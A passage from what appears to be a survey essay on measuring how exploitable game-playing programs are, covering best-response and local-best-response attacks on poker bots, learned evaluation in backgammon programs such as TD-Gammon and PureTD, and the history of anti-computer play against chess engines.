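Cepheus gets this protection from exhaustive computation. CFR+ learns by self-play, but it went through every decision in the game 1,579 times. The best-response calculation then checked the strategy against every possible opponent.

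### The hidden weakness of earlier winners

Earlier limit programs were far more exploitable than their match results suggested. They used a simplified version of the game, called an abstraction, that treated similar hands as the same hand. Johanson and colleagues measured seven programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition and found exploitabilities from 135 to 422 mbb. A program that folds every hand loses 750 mbb, the average of the two forced bets, and a strong professional aims to win at least 50. The best response to the most exploitable program would therefore have won more than eight times a professional's target.

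The competition ranking was a poor guide to exploitability. The top-ranked program in the group, Rockhopper, had an exploitability of 300. Hyperborean, from the University of Alberta, lost to it by only about 3 mbb a hand but was less than half as exploitable. PULPO, with an exploitability of 399, came first in that year's separate contest for winning the most from the whole field.

Cepheus later played long matches against several generations of Alberta's programs. Bowling and colleagues reported these results in mbb per hand. The losses to Cepheus have a margin of error of about 3 mbb per hand.

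| Program | Loss to its best response | Loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298 | 27 |
| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 19 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135 | 11 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9 |

Polaris narrowly beat professionals in 2008. The 2009 Hyperborean lost less to Cepheus than its predecessors did, but its exploitability had nearly doubled. Its developers had solved the simplified game in separate pieces, a method that gives no guarantee about worst-case losses. Matches against Cepheus did not reveal the problem because Cepheus, like any near-perfect player, plays safely.

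Longer training could also make a program more exploitable. Johanson and colleagues found that as CFR solved a simplified game, its strategy's exploitability in the full game fell quickly at first, then slowly rose, although the strategy kept improving in the simplified game. CFR was learning to rely on details that existed only in the simplification. Finer groupings of hands, however, consistently reduced exploitability.

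These figures assume an opponent who knows the program's whole strategy. Johanson and colleagues thought an opponent without this knowledge was unlikely to win the full 135 mbb from the least exploitable of the 2010 programs.

### No-limit poker and local best response

No-limit hold'em lets players bet any amount up to all their chips, and it is far too large for an exact best-response calculation. Programs of the mid-2010s simplified it by grouping hands and allowing only a few bet sizes. When an opponent bet some other amount, the program treated it as the most similar allowed size.

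Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, attacked such programs with a simple method called local best response. The attacker first treats all the hands the program could hold as equally likely. After each action, it calculates how often the program would have taken that action with each hand and adjusts the probabilities. If the program raises with kings twice as often as with sevens, a raise doubles the probability of kings relative to sevens.

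The attacker looks only one step ahead when choosing an action. For each bet it considers, it calculates how often the program would fold and how often the attacker would win if the program called and nobody bet again. It then takes the action with the highest average result. This is a crude way to play, since real hands often involve more betting, but the attacker knows exactly what its own cards are worth and how likely each of the program's hands is.

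The attack was enough to beat all four programs heavily. Lisý and Bowling tested the 2013 and 2014 versions of Hyperborean, along with Slumbot and Act1, which came second and third in the 2016 competition. Depending on the program, the attacker's best settings won between about 3,300 and 5,100 mbb a hand. Allowing for luck, each program was losing at least 3,180 mbb a hand, more than four times what it would lose by folding every hand. Even an attacker that could only call or fold won between 407 and 1,048 mbb.

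Slumbot had lost to the 2016 winner by only 12 mbb a hand, so the weakness was again not visible in the competition results. Slumbot also beat Act1, although Act1 was less exploitable in these tests. Most of the losses to the attacker came from how the programs grouped hands. Against the 2014 Hyperborean, the attacker did just as well when it used only bet sizes that the program had trained on.

Like the limit figures, these results depend on the attacker knowing how often the program would take each action with every possible hand. The professionals who beat the no-limit program Claudico in 2015 did not have this information. They won 91 mbb a hand, which poker players considered a huge margin, but this is a small fraction of what local best response won against other, similar programs.

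### Why a failed attack proves so little

The amount that local best response wins, as with any attack, is only a lower bound on the program's exploitability. When it loses, the bound is negative and tells us nothing new, because every strategy's exploitability is at least zero.

Lisý and Bowling tested a program that distinguished every hand but could only fold, call, bet the size of the pot or bet everything. When they limited the attacker to the same actions, it lost 536 mbb a hand. But an exact calculation for that restricted game showed that the best response would have won 90 mbb a hand. When they allowed the attacker 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, it won 2,403. A researcher who ran only the first test might have concluded that the program was safe.

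Local best response can also underperform because it is greedy. A player who calls every bet loses about 50 big blinds a hand to the true best response, which waits for all the shared cards and then bets everything if it is the favourite. Local best response won only 34 big blinds a hand when it could bet from the start, because it bet everything as soon as it was slightly ahead. It won 49 when it could bet only in the last two rounds, and the full 50 when it could bet only in the last round.

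Only a calculation that covers every possible opponent, like the one for limit hold'em, gives an upper bound.

### DeepStack and later no-limit programs

DeepStack, a no-limit program from Alberta and two universities in Prague, computes a new strategy each time it has to act instead of preparing a complete one in advance (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, *DeepStack*, 2017). A chess engine can do this from the current position alone, but that would be unsafe in poker because the best way to play the rest of a hand depends on what each player's earlier actions revealed.

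DeepStack therefore keeps two lists during a hand. The first records how likely DeepStack would be to hold each possible pair of cards, given how it has played so far. The second limits how much the opponent should be able to win with each possible pair. The new strategy must respect these limits, which prevents it from becoming more exploitable than the strategy it replaces. To keep the calculation manageable, DeepStack looks only a few actions ahead and uses a neural network to estimate what each pair would be worth after that. The researchers trained the network on millions of randomly generated poker situations that they had solved.

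Moravčík and colleagues proved an upper bound for this method. If the network's errors are always smaller than ε and each calculation runs for T rounds of CFR, then

exploitability < k₁ε + k₂/√T

where k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. But the version that played people considered only folding, calling, two or three bet sizes, and betting everything. This let it choose a move in under five seconds on one graphics card, and it also voided the guarantee. Even without that shortcut, the bound would require a limit on the network's error in every situation it might meet, which is much harder to establish than a small average error.

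DeepStack beat professionals in a study of 44,000 hands, and the researchers found it much harder to exploit than programs based on abstractions. As Timbers and colleagues note, poker researchers, including the DeepStack team, have used local best response in place of the full exploitability calculation. The result shows a real improvement over the older programs, but it doesn't set an upper limit on how exploitable DeepStack is.

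Other researchers measured the exploitability of similar methods exactly in smaller games. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017) tested ways of recalculating the strategy partway through a hand. In a cut-down form of hold'em, one simple method had an exploitability of 14.7 mbb when the researchers sorted hands into 200 groups, and 0.55 mbb with 30,000. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) tested a method that looks only part of the way ahead and lets the opponent choose among several ways of playing the rest of the hand. Exploitability in its small test game fell as the researchers added choices. These results are good reasons to trust the methods, though they could still make errors in the full no-limit game that don't appear in the small games.

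*DecisionHoldem* (2022) presents an open-source no-limit program and supports its claim to high-level play with wins over the programs Slumbot and OpenStack. These wins are weak evidence of how the program would do against a worst-case opponent, because the 2016 Slumbot did badly against local best response.

### Learned attackers and faster solvers

Local best response depends heavily on its settings. Timbers and colleagues cite another study in which the method's result against one fixed strategy ranged from a loss of 867 mbb to a win of 46 mbb, depending on which bets it could make. The method also needs a rule of thumb for valuing unfinished hands, and the one used in poker has no obvious equivalent in other games.

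Their alternative combines a tree search with a neural network trained to evaluate positions against the particular program under attack. Before each simulated continuation, the attacker samples the program's hidden cards according to how likely each hand is, given how the program has played so far. Whenever it is the program's turn in the simulation, the attacker uses the program's real strategy to choose the action. In games small enough to compute the exact best response, the method came close to it.

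An attacker with access only to the program's chosen moves, and not their probabilities, can estimate the probabilities by sampling the program's move many times in the same situation, or by training a copy that imitates the program. A poor copy weakens the attack, but whatever the attacker wins on average against the real program is still a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

Faster solvers could extend exact results to somewhat larger games. *GPU-CFR* (2026) reports an 80-fold speed-up of CFR from converting a game into a fixed sequence of operations for a graphics processor. It also cites a 2025 project that used such processors to run CFR on the card game Pasur. If the same gain carried over to limit hold'em, Cepheus's 68.5-day computation would take less than a day. The gain would make almost no difference to full no-limit hold'em, which has about 10^146 times as many decision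 points as limit hold'em.

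## Backgammon programs with learned evaluation and shallow search

Backgammon is the strongest evidence that learning can make a program hard to beat. Nobody has solved the game, and its best programs usually look only a turn or two ahead. Most of their strength comes from neural networks that learned by self-play or from other programs. These programs play better than the best humans, but it is less clear whether they are also hard to exploit.

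In backgammon, each player moves 15 checkers around a track of 24 points, in opposite directions, and the first to take them all off the board wins. Dice decide how far the checkers move. Two or more checkers on a point stop the opponent from landing there, while a lone checker can be hit and sent back to the start. A win counts double, as a "gammon", if the loser hasn't taken off any checkers. Before rolling, a player may use the doubling cube to offer to double the stakes. The opponent either passes and loses the current stake, or takes and plays on for twice as much, with the sole right to make the next double. The equity of a position is the average number of points a player wins from it.

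*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) puts the number of backgammon positions at over 10^20, close to the figure for checkers. But the checkers proof could skip most positions, while a backgammon calculation has to allow for all 21 distinct rolls at every turn. With about 20 legal moves for each roll, looking one turn further ahead multiplies the number of positions by about 400, compared with 30 to 40 in chess, so backgammon programs depend heavily on evaluation.

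### TD-Gammon

Gerald Tesauro built TD-Gammon at IBM in the early 1990s. Its neural network takes a description of the board and estimates each side's chances of winning a normal game or a gammon. The network has a single layer of units between input and output, with 80 units according to *Learning to Play* (2026). The first version evaluated the position after each legal move and chose the move that scored best.

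The network learned by temporal-difference learning, in which each estimate moves towards the estimate made one turn later. The later estimate is usually a little better, because it comes closer to the end of the game. After each move, the program changes every weight w in the network by

α × (new estimate − old estimate) × S

Here α is a small constant that sets the speed of learning. S measures how strongly w affected the estimates so far in the game, with each step counting λ times as much as the next. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives λ as 0.7.

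Suppose the network gives White a 60% chance of winning, and one move later only 50%. Let α be 0.1, and suppose the weight's effect was 0.2 on the 60% estimate and 0.3 on the only estimate before that. Then

S = 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.41

change in w = 0.1 × (0.50 − 0.60) × 0.41 = −0.0041

The earlier estimates now look too high, so the weight falls slightly. After the last move, the actual result replaces the new estimate. Over many games, information about results spreads backwards from the end, much as it does when a computer builds an endgame table, but the network stores approximations instead of exact results.

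TD-Gammon started from random weights and chose the moves for both sides in training. Early games could last thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in normal play. Within a few thousand games, the network had learned to hit checkers, avoid leaving its own exposed, and build blocking points. After 200,000 games, a version that received only the raw board position was about as good as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games. Tesauro then added hand-designed features from Neurogammon, such as the strength of a blockade, so the famous versions of TD-Gammon did not learn entirely from scratch.

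TD-Gammon 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against three leading players in 1991. Version 2.0, which also considered the opponent's next roll and reply, lost 7 points over 38 games in 1992. Version 2.1 lost by one point over 40 games to Bill Robertie, a former world champion.

These matches were too short to measure TD-Gammon's strength precisely. In recent games between programs, the standard deviation has been about 3 points a game. If Robertie's games varied as much, luck alone would typically have shifted the 40-game total by 3 × √40, or about 19 points. The experts' analysis of its moves is better evidence. Kit Woolsey, one of the highest-rated players at the time, thought its judgment of complex positions was far better than his own, though he thought humans still had an advantage in some technical positions that could be calculated. Experts also abandoned a standard way of playing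 several opening rolls because of TD-Gammon.

TD-Gammon's estimates were commonly wrong by a tenth of a point or more, which is more than the difference between many good and bad moves. Tesauro explained that it could still choose good moves because the positions it compared were very similar, so their errors were similar too and mostly cancelled. This helps much less with doubling decisions, which depend on the estimate itself. If gammons and later doubles are ignored, a player should take a double with at least a 25% chance of winning. Suppose the true chance is 27% and the program estimates 24%. It passes and loses 1 point, when taking would have lost 2 × (0.73 − 0.27) = 0.92 points on average, or 0.08 less.

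### Newer programs

Later programs continued to combine a neural network with a shallow search. *Wiggins's Boards, Blots, and Double Shots* describes a 2007 comparison in which the free program GNU Backgammon came out best, and a 2010 comparison in which the commercial program eXtreme Gammon (XG) did. XG is still widely regarded as one of the strongest programs, although its developer has not published how it was trained.

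*PureTD* (Strehl, 2026) describes GNU Backgammon's three small networks, which handle different phases of the game and use hand-designed features. GNU Backgammon's developers first trained the networks by self-play, then refined them using positions whose values they had estimated by playing each one out many times. At least four strong new programs appeared in 2026. The developers of three of them, Open Sage, Raccoon and Backgammon-NN, reported that self-play alone had stalled, and they used GNU Backgammon to supply training targets. Those three programs may have inherited some of GNU Backgammon's misjudgments.

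Strehl's own program, PureTD, learned only from self-play and received only the raw board and the state of the doubling cube. Its network has 563,000 weights, and training it with the published recipe takes about 250 million games, or 70 hours on one workstation. For most of this training, Strehl calculated the target for each estimate by averaging over all 21 possible rolls instead of using one random roll, which removed much of the luck from the training.

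PureTD, playing without look-ahead, beat GNU Backgammon by 0.085 points a game when neither program looked ahead, and by 0.027 when GNU Backgammon looked one turn ahead. With two turns of look-ahead, GNU Backgammon won by 0.021 points a game. A good enough learned evaluation can therefore replace some search, but search still helps. The error scores below (lower is better) fall with every extra turn of look-ahead.

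| Program | No look-ahead | One turn | Two turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| PureTD | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| GNU Backgammon | 2.21 | 1.25 | 0.51 |
| Open Sage | 2.11 | 1.24 | 0.40 |

### Rollouts and error scores

Backgammon players compare two moves with a rollout. A program plays out the position after each move hundreds or thousands of times with different dice rolls, and the move with the better average result is judged better. Rollouts often work well even with a mediocre program, because many of its mistakes affect both moves equally. Playing more games reduces the effect of luck, but it can't correct a mistake that the program makes every time.

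The scores in the table are performance ratings from XG's strongest standard analysis level, which uses shortened rollouts. The formula is

performance rating = 500 × equity lost ÷ number of unforced decisions

PureTD's rating of 0.80 therefore means it loses 0.0016 points per decision. A human who achieves 2.5 or lower can earn the title of Super Grand Master, which only two living players hold. Other programs define error rates differently. According to GNU Backgammon's *Overall rating*, the program's error rates averaged 1.4 times those of the older program Snowie 4 for the same play.

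Performance ratings agree fairly well with match results. If each player makes about 25 unforced decisions a game, the difference between GNU Backgammon's rating of 2.21 and PureTD's 0.80 implies that PureTD should win by about 0.07 points a game. The measured margin was 0.085.

But XG can't detect its own errors. A program that makes the same error gets a perfect score for that decision, and a program that finds a better move is marked down. Strehl gives a position where a hitting move was a blunder that lost at least 0.2 points according to XG's rollouts, but was the better move by about 0.1 according to PureTD's own rollouts. At least one of the programs is badly wrong, and there is no exact calculation to show which.

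### What the dice contribute

Tesauro thought that dice made self-play more reliable because they lead the program into varied positions even if it always chooses the move it rates highest. In a game without chance, a program training against itself might explore only a narrow set of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that happens to work in them. Tesauro cited such failures in checkers and Go. Strehl found that adding random moves during training brought little benefit, which supports Tesauro's view.

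Dice also tend to make evaluation smoother. Moving one checker by one point usually changes the chance of winning only slightly, whereas a small change in a chess position can turn a win into a loss. Gradual changes are easier for a network to estimate. *TDLeaf(lambda)* adds that this smoothness made a shallow search sufficient against humans, which is much harder in chess or Go.

The dice also make it nearly impossible to replay a winning line. Any particular roll other than a double has a 1 in 18 chance of coming up, so the chance of repeating a sequence of ten such rolls is about 1 in 3.6 trillion. But an opponent can aim for a type of position that the program misjudges, and adapt to each roll.

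Luck also makes a modest exploit hard to notice. With a standard deviation of 3 points a game, an opponent with an edge of 0.05 points would need to play about 14,400 games before that edge was twice the standard error of their average score. The attack on KataGo won nearly every game, so its success was obvious. Human players could use a small exploit in backgammon for years without proving that it worked.

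### Where the programs go wrong

Many of the known errors occur in back games. In a back game, a player who is far behind holds two or more points in the opponent's home area (the last quarter of the opponent's route) and waits to hit a late shot. Success depends on timing, because the player must keep a strong position elsewhere until the shot comes.

The errata list for Fortuitous Press' *Backgammon Boot Camp*, a textbook by Walter Trice, contains 26 positions where XG2 overturned results from the older program Snowie 3. Fifteen are in the chapter on back games. Eight of those involve doubling, and in all eight Snowie 3 had underestimated the player with the back game. Snowie 3 would have doubled too early in some positions, losing up to 0.095 points, and passed in others where it should have taken, losing 0.052 and 0.078 points. The largest error was 0.169 points, in a position where the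 back-game player had already hit a shot.

These errors are all in the same direction, which makes them easier for an opponent to exploit than random ones. Snowie 3 was a leading program when Trice began the book, and its errors became clear only after better programs appeared. Its successor already played back games much better, according to the 2002 review *Snowie 4*. We can't tell from the errata how many mistakes XG2 still makes, because they rely on XG2's own evaluations.

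Long blockades cause larger errors. A prime is a row of blocking points, and a full prime of six can't be jumped. A player who has trapped a checker far from home must often move the whole prime around the board, a few checkers at a time, without letting the trapped checker escape. *Positions that the bots screw up* (Chow, 2012) records a discussion among backgammon players of an artificial position in which one side had to roll a 6 to escape a blockade. The chance of a 6 is 11 in 36, or about 31%, and the players expected that side to lose most games without it. XG2's rollout gave that side a 79% chance of winning. The players concluded that XG2 couldn't bring the blockade home, so it kept losing games that a competent human would have won.

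Chow also posted a position from a real game. After a friend changed it by moving one checker, XG2 estimated a player's winning chances at 92% at one search depth and 53% at the next. Chow claimed that a human could easily set up a position like this and beat XG heavily from there, but he gave no match results.

Search doesn't always repair such errors. By default, GNU Backgammon looks further ahead only on moves that its quick evaluation rates within 0.16 points of the best, and on no more than eight of them. If the network underrates the right move badly enough, the program discards it before looking ahead.

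Doubling decisions are another weakness. Most programs, including XG and GNU Backgammon, learn to evaluate games without the doubling cube and then adjust the estimate with a formula. PureTD learned doubling decisions directly and beat a similar network that used the formula by 0.015 points a game. In one position, the formula missed a correct redouble, an error of 0.042 points.

In about two of every million games Strehl ran, PureTD and GNU Backgammon reached a complicated back game that neither could evaluate accurately, and both kept doubling. One game ended with a stake of 2^27, or about 134 million points. PureTD won it, which raised its average margin in that 10-million-game match from 0.027 points to about 13. Strehl therefore capped the result of each game at 128 points in the main comparisons. Any calculation of exploitability would need a similar limit, because unlimited doubling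 allows a program to lose any number of points.

### When steering towards a weak spot pays

In poker, a near-perfect opponent won only a small part of what a best response could win. In backgammon, by contrast, both players see the whole position, so a wrong move gives up equity against any opponent who plays well afterwards. Error scores therefore measure how much a program loses in the positions that ordinary games reach, but not what an opponent could gain by seeking unusual positions.

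Suppose a program loses g points on average when a certain type of position arises, counting all its mistakes from then on. Without steering, the position arises with probability p₀. An attacker can raise this to p but gives up c points on the way by choosing inferior moves. Steering pays if

(p − p₀) × g > c

If the attacker could force, in one extra game in five, the wrong pass that lost 0.078 points, the gain would be 0.2 × 0.078, or about 0.016 points a game. A single concession of 0.02 points on the way would cancel it. If a rare blockade loses the program a full point, but the attacker can steer the play into it only once in 100 games, the gain is just 0.01 points a game.

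The published errors are mostly for single decisions, however, and a back game can last many turns. If a program lost 0.02 points on each of 20 turns, g would be 0.4, and reaching a back game one extra time in five would be worth 0.08 points. The attacker could then make several small concessions and still come out ahead. If the program undervalues back games, it might even help by hitting the checkers that the attacker leaves exposed to get into one.

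Runaway doubling could be worth more. If an attacker could reach those confusing back games once in 1,000 games and win an average of 30 points in each, the gain would be 0.03 points a game, before subtracting the points lost by steering toward them. That is slightly more than PureTD's margin over GNU Backgammon with one turn of look-ahead. It is unknown whether anyone could reach these back games that often or play them well enough.

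### The missing test

Tesauro relied on matches and expert analysis, and Strehl on matches and error scores. Neither computed a best response or trained an opponent solely to beat one fixed program, so their matches give only lower bounds on exploitability. The value of backgammon is zero because both players have the same chance of moving first. PureTD without look-ahead lost 0.021 points a game to GNU Backgammon's two-turn search, so its exploitability is at least that much. The true figure could be slightly or many times higher. The claim that the best programs are nearly unexploitable is inferred from their low error scores and the difficulty of steering the game.

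A direct test looks feasible, at least against a program without look-ahead. GNU Backgammon can make about 34,000 moves a second without look-ahead on one processor core, so at 25 moves a game it could play its side of 250 million games in about two days. The attacker could start from PureTD's network and keep training against a fixed copy of GNU Backgammon. Even a weak backgammon player sometimes wins with lucky dice, so the attacker would avoid the problem that Timbers and colleagues met in chess, where an attacker that never won had nothing to learn from. To show an exploit and not just stronger play, the trained attacker would have to beat GNU Backgammon by clearly more than ordinary PureTD does, and preferably lose to programs that GNU Backgammon beats.

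## Anti-computer play in chess and why it stopped working

Nobody has yet trained an attacker against a backgammon program, but people attacked chess programs for about thirty years. In what they called anti-computer play, they chose moves because a program would answer them badly, even when other moves were better in general. Several methods worked, some repeatedly, but by about 2010 players could no longer win games with them against the best engines.

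### Matches on equal terms

The International Master David Levy bet in 1968 that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. He won the bet in 1978 and beat Cray Blitz, then the computer world champion, 4–0 in 1984. In 1989 he lost 0–4 to Deep Thought. At the yearly Aegon tournaments in The Hague, where humans played only against programs, the human side won 84–60 in 1992, tied 114–114 in 1994 and lost 148½–151½ in 1997.

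Grandmasters held out a little longer. The table gives results from the human side, without handicaps.

| Year | Human side | Program | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Kasparov | Deep Blue | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1997 | Kasparov | Deep Blue | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2002 | Kramnik | Deep Fritz 7 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2003 | Kasparov | Deep Junior | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2003 | Kasparov | X3D Fritz | 1 | 2 | 1 |
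| 2004 | Team of three, Bilbao | Hydra, Fritz, Junior | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 2005 | Adams | Hydra | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 2005 | Team of three, Bilbao | Hydra, Fritz, Junior | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 2006 | Kramnik | Deep Fritz 10 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 2008 | Milov | Rybka | 0 | 1 | 1 |

From 2004 on, the human players won two of 38 games. The second, Ruslan Ponomariov's win over Fritz in November 2005, was the last human win under regular competitive conditions, according to Kelemen's *How computers changed the world of chess* (2025).

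### The horizon effect

A chess program has to stop searching at some point, and it can't account for what happens after that. *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (Berliner, 1973) named the resulting errors the horizon effect. ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* reprints an example from Berliner's doctoral thesis, in which Black's pawns are about to win a white bishop on a4 and the program looks about three half-moves ahead.

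Suppose a program playing White can't save its bishop, which Black can take on the second half-move. The program searches for a better line and finds a pawn sacrifice that Black must answer. Black now takes the pawn on the second half-move and the bishop on the fourth, which the search doesn't reach. Because the search counts only the loss of the pawn, the program chooses the sacrifice. On its next turn the bishop still can't be saved, and the program may sacrifice another pawn to delay the loss again.

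Quiescence search, which plays out tactical moves before evaluating, reduced the horizon effect but did not remove it. In a 1992 encyclopedia article quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki, Tony Marsland still called the effect an unresolved defect. Quiescence search also does little against a quiet plan that takes ten moves to produce a threat, so human players had reason to prefer such plans to tactical traps.

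Deeper search pushed the horizon back. With about 35 legal moves in a typical position, alpha-beta search multiplies the work by about six for each extra half-move even in its best case, so looking ten half-moves further takes some 50 million times as much work. Stockfish 15.1 averages about 1.5 moves per half-move, so the same extra depth takes only about 58 times as much.

Ponomariov's win over Fritz is the best-documented late example of the horizon effect. Levy was the arbiter, and he reported the game in *Bilbao* (2005). Fritz gave up a pawn on move 6 for quicker development, in a type of position where quick development was worth too little. Ponomariov was consolidating his extra pawn when he played 31.g4, forgetting that Fritz could capture the pawn en passant. He wanted to resign. By move 39 Fritz could have won by exchanging queens and advancing its f-pawn, but it played 39...Bc2,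 attacking a bishop. The game continued:

40.Qxh4 gxh4 41.Rc1 Rxb3 42.Nxb3 Bxb3 43.a5 Nc4 44.b5 Ba4 45.bxa6 Bc6 46.a7 Kg7 47.a6 Ba8 48.Rb1

Fritz's operator resigned here. Fritz still had a bishop and knight for a rook, so a count of the pieces would not have shown that it was lost, but White's two advanced pawns on the a-file were about to win decisive material. The line from 39...Bc2 to the end is 18 half-moves long, and Fritz would have had to search a few more to find the loss. Levy judged that a search this deep was well beyond Fritz's ability. Fritz made a second mistake with 41...Rxb3, according to the published notes, which suggest that 41...Bxb3 would have left White only clearly better.

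Ponomariov had not steered Fritz towards this mistake, and he was losing when it happened. He did not win again in the event, losing to Junior and Hydra and drawing his last game. Fritz's early pawn sacrifice was closer to a general weakness, but a single error decided the game.

### Closed positions and slow plans

In a closed position the pawns block each other and captures are rare. A plan may be to spend five moves bringing a knight to a better square and then prepare one pawn advance. For many moves nothing changes that a shallow search would detect, so the program's choices depend almost entirely on its evaluation, which in the 1990s was crude in such positions.

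Vladimir Kramnik's 2002 match with Deep Fritz in Bahrain is the clearest success for anti-computer play at grandmaster level. He won games 2 and 3 by playing conservatively for long-term advantages that the program's search did not reach. This was a general weakness, and Kramnik had time to look for it because the organisers froze the program's code before the match and he practised against a copy for several months. He then lost game 5 through a blunder and game 6 after sacrificing a piece for an attack, the kind of play in which computers were strongest. In 2003 Kasparov beat X3D Fritz in a game with blocked pawns.

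Kramnik tried the same approach against Deep Fritz in 2006, again with a copy of the program to study beforehand, though for a shorter time. He kept the first five games quiet and drew four, though some commentators thought he had missed a win in the first game. He lost the other by overlooking a checkmate in one move. In the last game he needed a win to tie the match, so he chose a sharper opening, and he lost. Quiet play still protected him fairly well but no longer won games.

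Michael Adams's 5½–½ defeat by Hydra, a machine with 64 processors, is weaker evidence. Some critics thought he had prepared less thoroughly than Kasparov and Kramnik did for their matches, so we can't infer from the result how well a determined anti-computer player would have done.

Reasonable evidence suggests that evaluation and search both improved. In game 2 of the 1997 match, Kasparov expected Deep Blue to go after a pawn with its queen, but it played the quiet move Be4, which left him almost no active play. According to Leela Chess Zero's 2018 blog post *Achilles heel of Chess engines*, ordinary engines could find moves like this by 2005, and by 2018 they easily searched more than 25 half-moves ahead. They still moved their pieces back and forth in closed positions, but people could no longer trick them into making their positions worse, and the engines found breakthroughs much more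 often.

Faster computers were only part of the explanation. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won nine games and drew one in a tournament in Buenos Aires, for a performance rating of 2898. It searched fewer than 20,000 positions a second, while Deep Blue had searched about 200 million. Better software must have made up for most of that difference, though a good tournament score doesn't show how well the phone would have played against an opponent who blocked the position on purpose.

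Any claim about which improvement mattered most in closed positions is a guess. A proper test would try the old human winning methods against engines with the new search and the old evaluation, and against engines with the old search and the new evaluation. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

### Opening books

Programs of this period took their first moves from an opening book. Some opponents played an odd move early to take the program out of its book, expecting it to play the opening badly on its own. In game 3 of the 1997 match, Kasparov opened with 1.d3, which grandmasters almost never play, and the game was drawn. He used unusual openings in other games too, and wrote during the match that while playing anti-computer chess he was also playing "anti-Kasparov chess". An odd first move also puts the human in an unfamiliar position, and it usually gives the program an easy one.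 Kasparov lost the match in game 6, after an early blunder in a standard opening.

IBM's team could also change Deep Blue between games, and said it had used the time to repair weaknesses that earlier games revealed. Kasparov had no access to Deep Blue's recent games.

Attacking a particular line in the engine's opening book worked much better, as it did for the people who replayed their wins against Crafty. The cause is well documented because Hyatt, who wrote Crafty, also built the fix, which adjusted the book according to results. *Book Learning*, on the Chessprogramming wiki, describes a second method, in which the engine uses its own evaluations from the first few searches after the book ends, so it can detect a bad line before it loses.

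Learning from results made programs vulnerable to a new kind of attack. A programmer could deliberately play badly in some opening, let a rival's program learn that the line was good for it, and then play the same line properly in a tournament. A program that learned only from results could not tell whether it had won because the line was good or because its opponent had lost on purpose.

Varying a program's moves stopped opponents from beating it with memorised lines, but this solved only part of the problem. Ban pointed out that when a program varied its play after a loss, the move it changed was not the one that had lost the game, and was probably not even bad. The program no longer repeated that game, but the misjudgment that caused the loss remained.

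### Programs that avoided draws

Some programs could be baited into losing games they could easily have drawn. Suppose a blocked position is equal, but the engine evaluates it as two pawns in its favour. Under the fifty-move rule, the engine can avoid a draw only by capturing something or advancing a pawn. If it evaluates a draw as zero and some pawn advance as half a pawn in its favour, it will choose the advance, even if the advance loses.

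Junior nearly lost this way in the last round at Bilbao in 2005. According to Levy's report, *8:4 final score for the machines* (2005), its game with Ponomariov was completely blocked by move 18. Junior evaluated its side as slightly better, so its operator, Amir Ban, played on. For almost 50 moves neither side captured anything or moved a pawn. Then Junior pushed its f-pawn twice, which gave Ponomariov real winning chances before the game ended in a draw by repetition. The timing fits well with an attempt to avoid a draw under the fifty-move rule, though Levy doesn't mention the rule.

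Hikaru Nakamura used anti-computer play methodically in one-minute games against a computer on the Internet Chess Club, according to a reader's account in *More on computers and humans* (Mackenzie, February 2008). He would sacrifice material to block the position, then draw under the fifty-move rule while a piece or two behind. The computer was rated 3600 and Nakamura 3300, so his expected score under the Elo formula was about 15%, and every draw gained him rating points. The draws were repeatable and came from a general weakness, but they did not make the program exploitable in the strict sense, because a half-point only matches the average value of chess.

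His win over Rybka that year went further. Copeland describes the game, in which each player had three minutes, in *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess*. Rybka, then the top engine, gained space until the pawns were locked. Nakamura then gave up each of his rooks for a bishop or knight. Rooks need open lines, so they were worth little in this position. As a draw under the fifty-move rule approached, Rybka made a serious mistake by breaking the position open with a pawn. Later, very short of time, it misjudged a fortress, a position that the side with more material can't break into. Nakamura broke through, promoted most of his pawns to bishops and gave checkmate on move 271. Rybka had averaged less than 0.7 seconds a move.

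Copeland, who watched such games live, recalls that masters found these methods by trial and error while the engine repeated its mistakes, though he is cautious about his memory. Nakamura's win comes closest to an exploit of all the human wins here, because he had practised the plan many times and aimed it at a known weakness. But the repeated results were mostly draws, and the one well-documented win was played at a very fast time limit.

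Engines often have a setting, usually called contempt, that sets the value of a draw. If a draw counts as −0.2, the engine will turn one down for a move it evaluates at −0.1. Setting the value to zero prevents that mistake, but it probably would not have stopped Rybka from playing the pawn break. On the usual count of 5 points for a rook and 3 for a bishop or knight, Rybka had gained about four pawns' worth of material, so it would very likely have rated the break above zero anyway. The more plausible fix is an evaluation and search good enough to detect that the extra material is useless or that the break loses.

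### Andrew Tang against Leela

Leela Chess Zero learned by self-play and chose its moves quite differently from Rybka, so the old anti-computer methods might have worked again. In an early test in April 2018, the grandmaster Andrew Tang, a specialist in very fast chess, played it 44 times. Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang Defends Humanity Against Leela Chess Zero* covers the match. Leela used an early network on one ordinary graphics card.

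Tang lost all six of the slower games against Leela, played at 15 or 5 minutes a side with two seconds added per move. In eight one-minute games he drew three, all by using fortresses and the fifty-move rule. He then chose the time limits for another 30 games, mostly 15 seconds a side, and scored one win and three draws. His total of 4 points out of 44 corresponds to a rating 400 points below Leela's.

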